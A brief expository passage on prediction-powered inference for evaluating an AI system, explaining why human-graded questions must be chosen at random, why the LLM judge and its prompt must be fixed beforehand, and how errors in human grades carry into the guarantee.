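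Prediction-powered inference still requires both samples to come from the population that the system will serve. The company must choose the human-graded questions at random. If it sends people only the cases that are difficult for the judge, the correction will be wrong for the rest. It must also settle on the judge and its prompt before using the human grades, because tuning the judge to match the grades on those 200 questions would make the correction too small. The method still treats the human grades as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the guarantee.
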